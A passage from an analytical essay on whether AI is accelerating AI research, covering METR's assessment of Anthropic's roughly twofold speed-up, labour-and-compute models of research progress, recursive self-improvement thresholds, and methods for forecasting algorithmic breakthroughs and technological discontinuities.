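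### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Faster routines and better quantum circuits do not show whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole. The best public evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the working time of about two and a half people, and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

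The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

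METR gives two possible interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

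nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. The break in the overall trend in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Coding agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, which people usually credit to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's could be the same gain arriving a year later.

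The lower estimate of 1.4× fits this account, since a company that is catching up with its rivals speeds up by more than the field as a whole. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its own break, though it may not have scaled up the training until later. METR also had evidence about causes that outsiders lack, so no one can settle the question from the public data alone.

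OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This suggests that AI has become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers. But the share may have started near zero, and it measures how much the researchers use AI rather than how much AI speeds up their research.

### What outsiders could not see

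Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The missing parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, although they can still debate the 1.9 figure.

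Anthropic's August risk report shows how much such editing can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

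Secrecy can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a laboratory doubles its speed and releases each model six months after finishing it. By the time the first faster model comes out, the laboratory has made another six months of progress, equal to a year at the old rate. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed. Including the unreleased models makes that hard to believe, and the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

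*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that a leading company may be able to keep improvements in algorithms, data or hardware from spreading to the rest of the industry. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but three competitors released reasoning models with similar scores within six months. One simple idea is probably hard to keep secret, since others can find it themselves, but thousands of small improvements to data and code would be much harder to copy.

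### Labour and compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them four times as productive does not make research four times as fast. A simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research captures this:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments rather than for a model's final training run. The table shows some results, with today's speed set at 1.

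| Labour | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | unchanged | 2.1× |
| 10× | unchanged | 3.5× |
| unchanged | 4× | 1.9× |
| 4× | 2× | 2.9× |
| 4× | 4× | 4× |

Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. The exponents are judgements, and the formula is unlikely to hold for extreme values. Under the formula, a thousand times as much labour with no extra compute would make progress 45 times as fast, but researchers would probably spend most of their time waiting for results.

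Cotra uses a similar model to work out what METR's finding implies. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If the two have contributed equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times. With equal exponents for labour and research compute, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour multiplier today may be around 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

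A tenfold rise in this sense is like every researcher thinking, reading, writing and talking ten times faster, which is worth much more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research applied the same strict definition to an earlier claim by Anthropic and considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely at that time.

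Controlled measurements are still rare. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The trial did not include people working without AI, so it does not measure the total benefit. The task also had a clear score, and AI tends to do best on such tasks.

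In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same model to challenge METR's 80% figure. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many experiments to run, and the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times as much compute. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 36% of the speed-up to research compute and 44%, less than half, to AI's direct help. The other 20% is still attributed to other causes.

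METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but this argument concerns research compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, cites an Anthropic researcher who no longer felt limited by code, only by ideas and compute. It also identifies the weakest assumption, that extra compute always costs the same. If the price rises steeply, the company buys less compute and more of the credit goes to AI. AI's share of the credit would return to 80% if the price rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

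Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the split is only as reliable as that inference. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because if Anthropic added compute after AI had made experiments more worthwhile, and for that reason, AI was still the original cause. The distinction matters most for predicting future progress. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips or a legal limit on research compute would slow progress considerably, however good the AI researchers became.

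### When progress feeds on itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with a formula that Cunningham and colleagues adapt to AI:

growth rate of efficiency = effort^λ / efficiency^β

Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. λ measures how much additional effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as efficiency rises. The returns to research effort are λ/β. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so it is 1 if both triple every year.

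Suppose AI does all the research and compute is no obstacle, so that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. The exponent of efficiency then becomes λ − β. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones depend on the returns as follows, with λ set at 1:

| Returns to research effort | Time for each doubling, in months |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
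| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

If the returns are above 1, each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, and progress accelerates without additional people or chips. Full automation alone does not guarantee this. The threshold is higher if research compute is fixed. Doubling AI labour then multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, so the returns have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

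AI still does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which implies that the returns to effort are 1. Multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Progress is therefore self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or roughly 15%.

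The estimate of the actual figure uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, and assumes that AI had given no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, even with a reported gain that the staff probably overstated.

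The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in effort, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the fourfold gain applies only to labour. With Greenblatt's exponent, that gain raises research effort 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point, which is below both thresholds. The 9% and 5% figures are averages over more than a year in which AI was clearly becoming more useful, so the latest point may have added much more than the first.

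The loop could also accelerate without producing many breakthroughs. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will become very good at improvements that benchmarks can measure, while remaining worse at finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new settings, or at what researchers call taste. In one test of taste, researchers at Anthropic compared AI and human choices about what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. A narrow search could also happen to find a broadly useful method, such as one that lets a model update its weights efficiently during use.

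### If ideas need compute to pay off

Compute could limit automated research even if experiments needed none. Many past improvements helped more at larger scales, so a better idea may bring little benefit until someone uses it in a larger training run. Forethought gives figures for this scale dependence, based on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and transformers.

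| Training compute | Efficiency gain, 2017–2025 | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Growing as it did historically | 21,400× | About 7 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 155× | About 13 months |

Holding compute fixed roughly halves the speed of algorithmic progress, and almost all of the remaining 155× comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Without that change, progress at 10¹⁸ operations would have been very slow. The numbers are uncertain, because Gundlach's team has since cut its comparable total for 2023 by about half, but the contrast between the two rows is large.

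Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea in their appendix, where capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, with *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 20 adds nothing until *T* grows as well. In this model, a million AI researchers could produce excellent algorithms that no existing computer was large enough to benefit from. Gundlach and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that limits on energy, chips or the size of training runs might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

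There are good reasons not to project the 155× figure forward. Researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because compute was growing and companies needed such methods. With fixed compute, researchers would look harder for methods that help at their current scale, though nobody knows how many exist. Forethought adds that larger scales may make new kinds of improvement possible. Experience with training at 10¹⁸ operations would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find at 10²⁷, even if compute stopped growing there.

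The figures also leave out reinforcement learning, the source of the largest recent gain. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends on scale too, since reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, but nobody has measured this properly. Some other improvements help less as compute grows. One study that Forethought cites found this for filtering training data, and found that with enough compute, no filtering is best.

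Automated search has particular difficulty with methods whose benefits depend on scale. A system like AlphaEvolve works best when it can test thousands of candidates using little compute for each, but scale-dependent methods look least impressive in small training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, an early form of the key-value sharing that shrinks a model's cache. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. An automated search that ranked designs by their score at one small size would probably have discarded it. AI agents could instead train each promising design at several sizes and compare how performance changes with size. This takes more compute per idea, but it is routine work that agents should be good at.

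For now, compute is not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. A company that divides its compute similarly could make its largest run several times larger without buying more chips, though it would have to give up experiments. Better models also bring in money for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. New data centres take longer to build than new algorithms take to test, so this feedback loop is slower than the one through research. If it continues, ideas that depend on scale will keep becoming more valuable, and AI researchers will have larger machines for finding new ones.

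## Forecasting discoveries that have not been made

No one can list the methods that will matter in 2030, but any forecast of AI progress over several years includes a guess about them. A forecaster can assume that discoveries will keep adding to progress at their past average rate, or can estimate how often large ones arrive and how much progress each adds. Either way, the forecast depends on whether progress comes mostly from a few big ideas or from many small ones, which people have argued about since at least 2008.

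### Folding discoveries into an average

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much training compute a human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological systems, mainly the human brain. The most extreme comparison, with all the brains in evolutionary history, gave about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra then projected growth in spending, falling computing prices and better algorithms to estimate when effective compute would meet the requirement. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

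Cotra distinguished algorithmic breakthroughs that would make it feasible to train such a model, where it had been practically impossible, from steady algorithmic improvement at a fixed yearly rate. An invention like the transformer, which makes training cheaper, falls under steady improvement.

Cotra based her estimate of that rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved at a similar pace, with its running time halving about every 13 months for 21 years. But researchers can't optimise directly for a model that nobody has built, as they can for a narrow benchmark. A human-level model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra therefore chose a slower rate of about 30% a year.

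That rate now looks much too low. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses a report card by John Crox to compare the rate with later data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Assumed in the forecast | Epoch AI's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Over ten years, growth of 1.3× a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and growth of 3× a year multiplies it by 59,000. Alexander describes the report's distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. By simple division, covering that distance at 3.6× a year takes 22 years. Correcting only the growth rate for algorithms cuts that to 13 years, and correcting all the growth rates cuts it to 12. Crox's fuller calculation used a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model. That version had predicted human-level AI in 2043, and the new growth rates moved the date to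 2030.

Alexander explains this by arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements. The effect of scale probably contributed too. Hernandez and Brown held performance at the 2012 level, so each new design reached it with less compute, and methods like the transformer show little of their advantage with small amounts of compute.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The model still used a single number for the rate of progress, a choice the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised for making the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Using a range of 1.3× to 3× for the rate would have shown that this input alone could shift the forecast by almost a decade.

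Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on more basic grounds. He expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but engineers could by 1920. Alexander sees no such shift so far and considers reasoning models too small a change to qualify. Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. That argument has held up well, since it required only that either deep learning or an alternative be fast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, maintains that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, perhaps by luck.

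### Counting breakthroughs

A forecaster can instead treat breakthroughs as random events that arrive at an average rate of λ a year. Divide a period of *T* years into *n* short slices. The chance of a breakthrough in one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of none in the whole period is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), and the chance of at least one breakthrough is:

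P = 1 − e^(−λT)

Counting deep image networks (2012), the transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024) gives three breakthroughs in the 14 years to 2026, so λ is 0.21. A broader count might add connections that skip layers (2015), the Chinchilla correction (2022) and chain-of-thought prompting (2022), which would double λ to 0.43. A narrower count might include only the transformer.

| Breakthroughs in 14 years | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
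|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 19% | 47% | 66% | 88% |
| 6 | 35% | 72% | 88% | 99% |

The rows describe the same history. Two people who put the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2029 at 19% and 72% may disagree only about what "breakthrough" means, so forecasters have to define how large a gain counts as one before they give a probability.

Even with an agreed definition, the estimate has a wide range because it rests on only three events. A 95% interval for the underlying rate is 0.04 to 0.63 a year, which puts the chance of another event within three years between 12% and 85%. The count also depends on hindsight. In 2017 the transformer looked like a good way to translate text, so a list drawn up that year might have left it out. The list for 2026 could have similar gaps.

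The rate of discovery also need not be constant. More researchers, and now AI systems, are looking for ideas, but the easiest ones get used up. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander suggests that these effects usually cancel out, but he expects the growth in AI research to outweigh the loss of easy ideas this time. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a T/(a + T) chance of ending within the next *T*. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of a successor to it within about five years.

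This rule is just as sensitive to the choice of event. Reasoning models are two years old, so the formula gives a 60% chance of something comparable within three years. Under Lindy's law, every year without a successor also makes one less likely in the next year, whereas under a constant rate the wait makes no difference.

Alexander adds that laboratories have little reason to risk trying a new paradigm while adding compute still improves the current one. If progress stalled, they would try the many proposals already available. On this view, breakthroughs depend partly on how much laboratories need them, so neither formula describes them well, and extrapolating the current trend might forecast progress correctly even if language models reach a limit.

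Some discoveries have no past examples to count. Tom Davidson designed a model for such cases, which Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* introduces through someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built a human-level system. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, every year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the estimate for the next year is:

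v / (v/f + n)

Here *f* is the estimated chance of success in the first year, and *v*, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. With *f* at 1%, *v* at 1 and 70 years of failure, the chance for next year is 1/170, or 0.6%. Raising *f* to 10% makes it 1/80, or 1.3%. The method stops people from treating an unprecedented event as impossible, but by design it leaves out any evidence that researchers are getting close, so it is a rather uninformative starting point for a forecast in 2026.

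### Converting a breakthrough into time

The arrival rate alone says nothing about how far a breakthrough would bring forward a given capability. If effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year, a one-off gain of *g* is worth as many years as growth would need to multiply effective compute by *g*:

time saved = ln g / ln r

With training compute growing fourfold a year and software improving threefold, *r* is 12, and a tenfold gain saves 2.303/2.485 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If software instead improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, *r* is 40.

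| One-off gain | r = 3.6 | r = 12 | r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 2× | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 10× | 22 months | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| 100× | 43 months | 22 months | 15 months |

A given breakthrough saves less time when progress is already fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of 2× and occasionally of 10× (quoted by Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). At *r* = 12, even a tenfold improvement saves less than a year.

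A change in the rate of progress can matter much more. If the logarithm of effective compute starts to grow twice as fast, so that yearly growth goes from 12× to 144×, the remaining time to any target halves. That saves two years for a target four years away and five years for a target ten years away. The tenfold gain saves 11 months in both cases, so it saves more time only for targets less than 22 months away.

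Doubling the speed of software progress alone shortens the wait less, because compute keeps growing at its old pace. Software then improves 9× a year instead of 3×, *r* rises from 12 to 36, and a four-year wait becomes 2.8 years. A method whose advantage grows with scale, like the transformer, has an effect between those of a one-off gain and a full doubling. With compute growing fourfold a year, a new method whose advantage grew as the transformer's did over the LSTM would raise *r* from 12 to about 20 and cut a four-year wait to 3.3 years, before counting any immediate gain.

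The historical rate of progress already includes the effect of past breakthroughs, so a forecast that adds the usual number of new ones to the trend counts them twice and predicts a date that is too early. Suppose the three breakthroughs since 2012 each contributed a factor of ten. Together they contributed a factor of 1.64 a year, and without any new ones *r* would fall from 12 to 7.3. A target that the trend puts five years away would then take 6.2 years. If breakthroughs continue at the rate of three per 14 years, the chance of none in the next five years is 34%, and the chance of two or more is 29%. A forecast based on the smooth trend can therefore be right on average and still be wrong by a year or so in either direction.

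The formula also assumes that more compute would eventually produce the capability without the breakthrough. That may be false, since there may be skills that current designs cannot learn at any scale. For such a skill, the time saved depends on when someone would otherwise have made the discovery, which cannot be calculated from a growth rate.

### Deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have the longest-running argument about the size of future discoveries. They debated it on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expects that a few powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. He thinks a team that found one could build an AI better at finding the next, and might move far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects capability to come from an enormous number of small contributions from many teams.

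Yudkowsky's best evidence from biology is that human brains are closely related to chimpanzee brains, yet humans came to dominate the planet and chimpanzees cannot do science. A modest change in brain design seems to have had a huge effect. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replies that culture explains the difference. Language and free hands let people pass on discoveries accurately, and culture brings few benefits until a species has enough of it. Once humans passed that threshold, they accumulated knowledge over many generations without needing a special architecture in each brain.

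Hanson began his own case with evidence from innovation research that most economic and technical value comes from many small improvements. Large, widely useful inventions are rarer and usually depend on smaller ones. He added that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that older researchers tended to see new designs as rearrangements of earlier ones. He expected future AI to get its abilities mainly from a vast stock of knowledge. His example was Cyc, which stored a great deal of knowledge, although he conceded that it did not yet learn quickly.

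Language models provide evidence for both sides. They needed vast knowledge, but they absorbed it from text through one fairly simple learning procedure. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the algorithmic gain up to 2023, which supports the view that progress comes from a few large ideas. That figure excludes data and post-training, where much of the work consists of many small improvements.

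AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument. Yudkowsky pointed to how quickly it overtook human play after learning Go from self-play alone, without human knowledge of the game. Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big advance should barely change an estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should barely change an estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using citations. The distribution of citations among papers is remarkably similar across fields after adjusting for each field's average, so if AI progress were unusually concentrated, its citations should be too. He later acknowledged that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, in which case the test would not measure its size.

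Whether the transformer and reasoning models count as two large advances in a row depends on how you measure them, but neither gave one team a lasting lead. Three competitors matched o1-preview within six months. So far this supports Hanson on how advances spread, even if Yudkowsky was closer on how much a single idea can contribute. Hanson's view also led him to misjudge timing badly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because he expected small steps to give plenty of warning, but they can arrive very quickly when enough people and chips are producing them.

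### Why a worse version usually comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a more general reason to expect gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will normally build it earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already visibly transform the economy. Christiano therefore predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the historical record.

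The past cases fit the first part well. Attention improved recurrent translation systems three years before the transformer, Facebook's darkforest combined deep networks with tree search before AlphaGo's victory became public, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on correct solutions before o1. But a worse version gives warning only if someone recognises what it could lead to, and most people ignored these forerunners or did not see where they led.

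Rob Bensinger raised a different doubt during a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He did not see why the usual size of innovations should bear on whether some algorithm could reason about science as well as a person without much compute, since that is a fact about the world. The natural answer is that if thousands of researchers have worked on one kind of method and found only small improvements, a huge improvement to similar methods becomes less likely. That argument is strong for variants of current methods and weaker for designs that few people have tried.

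### Byrnes's missing paradigm

Steven Byrnes thinks such a design exists and regards the human brain as proof. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that companies are compensating with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

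His numbers are far from the mainstream:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level AI from scratch | About one consumer graphics card |
| Compute compared with training language models in 2022 | 1,000 times less |
| Research needed to go from an early, clearly relevant system to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
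| Time until human-level AI, as of 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years |

*AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects it to take so little research because a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did, instead of starting by imitating human text. Most of the difficulty would come before the system could do anything that language models can't already do. After that, it could improve past human level with little extra work.

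Byrnes responds to the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable method. He grants that overlooked ideas with large profit potential are rare, but names a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that a million-dollar prize does not guarantee a quick solution, since the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when he wrote.

Another objection is that language models will discover the new paradigm themselves as AI research is gradually automated. Byrnes doubted this and expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming libraries. The groundbreaking mathematics they have produced is evidence against his view. He added that it would make little difference to him if they did find the paradigm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

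A discovery that needed little compute would spread almost instantly, since by Byrnes's estimate tens of thousands of groups could use it. Those same groups could also have stumbled on it already. As budgets grow, researchers eventually notice a method like the transformer, whose advantage becomes obvious at scale, but larger budgets don't help them find an idea that needs only one graphics card.

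In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that if the core learning algorithm of language models has improved only about tenfold since the transformer, researchers got close to the ceiling soon after finding the right approach, and the same could happen with the next one. He calls this weak evidence and notes that image recognition might have progressed differently. It probably did, since its efficiency improved through a long series of changes.

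The brain is proof that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people will find one soon or that the first working copy will be nearly as efficient as the brain. Byrnes himself calls existing simulations based on theories of the cortex "unimpressive toy models". His scenario therefore deserves some probability, but the historical counts cannot be used to estimate how much, because no past breakthrough in AI looked like it.

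### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts studied how often technological progress breaks sharply from its trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group looked for events that brought at least a century's worth of progress at the previous rate and were clearly outside any plausible extrapolation. Ten events qualified, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

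About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. The rate was about 0.1% a year per trend, and jumps of this size made up 14% of all progress. These numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that it suspected of containing jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies chosen roughly at random. He estimates that 8% to 24% of technologies have a big discontinuity, and that those that ever have one have about a 1% chance of it each year. Multiplying the two gives 0.08% to 0.24% a year, close to Grace's 0.1%.

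AI Impacts (2015) counted an average of 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress per trend in product features, such as the size of ships, but only 0.3 per trend in overall product performance. None of the six performance trends jumped by a century's progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, multiplied the energy released per kilogram of explosive by thousands, but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. An index of general AI capability is closer to a measure of overall performance, which lowers the base rate further.

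These base rates are weaker evidence against AI breakthroughs than they seem, because the threshold is very high when progress is already fast. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a ten-year jump requires a gain of 12¹⁰, or about 60 billion. The transformer's estimated gain of 352× over the LSTM would be worth 2.4 years, and the tenfold gain from reasoning training less than one. A technology could therefore have several breakthroughs as important as the transformer and still count as smooth in this survey. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the low base rate suggests. That conclusion still allows for one idea to shift timelines by a year or two.

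Some of the jumps resulted from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far. They improved for 16 years, and when they could cross the Atlantic in 1919, the record speed for a crossing jumped about fourfold. The intercontinental missile of 1957 was even more predictable. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at several thousand knots to cross an ocean, so anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have foreseen the jump.

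### What researchers and forecasters expect

Opinion surveys are a poor guide to the next discovery. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum essay from around early 2025, says that most AI experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to human-level AI, and that most experts and skilled forecasters expect human-level AI in roughly 50 to 100 years. This summary is second-hand, comes from someone arguing for long timelines, and predates the mathematics and research results of 2026.

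Even if most researchers are right that scaling is not enough and something is missing, that does not imply a long wait. Someone who believes human-level AI needs a discovery as large as the transformer could still, using Alexander's estimate, give that discovery a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Surveys that cover only whether current methods will suffice omit the more useful question of how soon a replacement might come.

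Forecasts that name both a method and a date are rare. *AI 2027* is one, covering recurrent reasoning and memory, whereas Pachocki's forecast of advances in pretraining gives a date but no method. Forecasters more often cite continual learning as a reason for long timelines than estimate the probability that it will be achieved.

The better-documented forecasts are about results. Progress on Go, the MATH benchmark and Olympiad gold mostly came sooner than forecast, while reinforcement learning had somewhat less effect in 2025 than people hoped. A useful forecast of continual learning would also have to specify a result. Otherwise, people could argue afterwards over whether a system that keeps good notes had fulfilled the forecast.

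### Early signs and false alarms

Large gains in AI have usually left traces beforehand. The difficulty is that unsuccessful ideas leave similar ones.

| Early sign | A case that led to a large gain | A case that has led to little so far |
|---|---|---|
| A limited version already works | Attention in recurrent translation systems, before the transformer | Elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting but also learning |
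| A small project gets striking scores | DanNet's contest wins in 2011, before AlexNet | The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's scores on grid puzzles |
| A new design does better across a range of budgets | The transformer against the LSTM | xLSTM, which beat a standard transformer at every budget tested but has not replaced it |

No one has kept a complete list of failures, so nobody knows the exact rate of false alarms. Many remedies for catastrophic forgetting never became standard, which suggests that the rate is high.

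An example with invented numbers shows why signs that look obvious afterwards can be weak beforehand. Suppose 1 in 100 promising methods will produce a large gain, and that 90% of those methods and 20% of the rest do well in a small test. Out of 10,000 methods, 90 breakthroughs and 1,980 others then pass, so a method that passes has only about a 4% chance of being a breakthrough. Now suppose researchers also check whether the advantage of each method that passed grows with model size, and that 80% of the breakthroughs but only 5% of the others pass this second test. That leaves 72 breakthroughs and 99 others, which raises the chance to about 42%.

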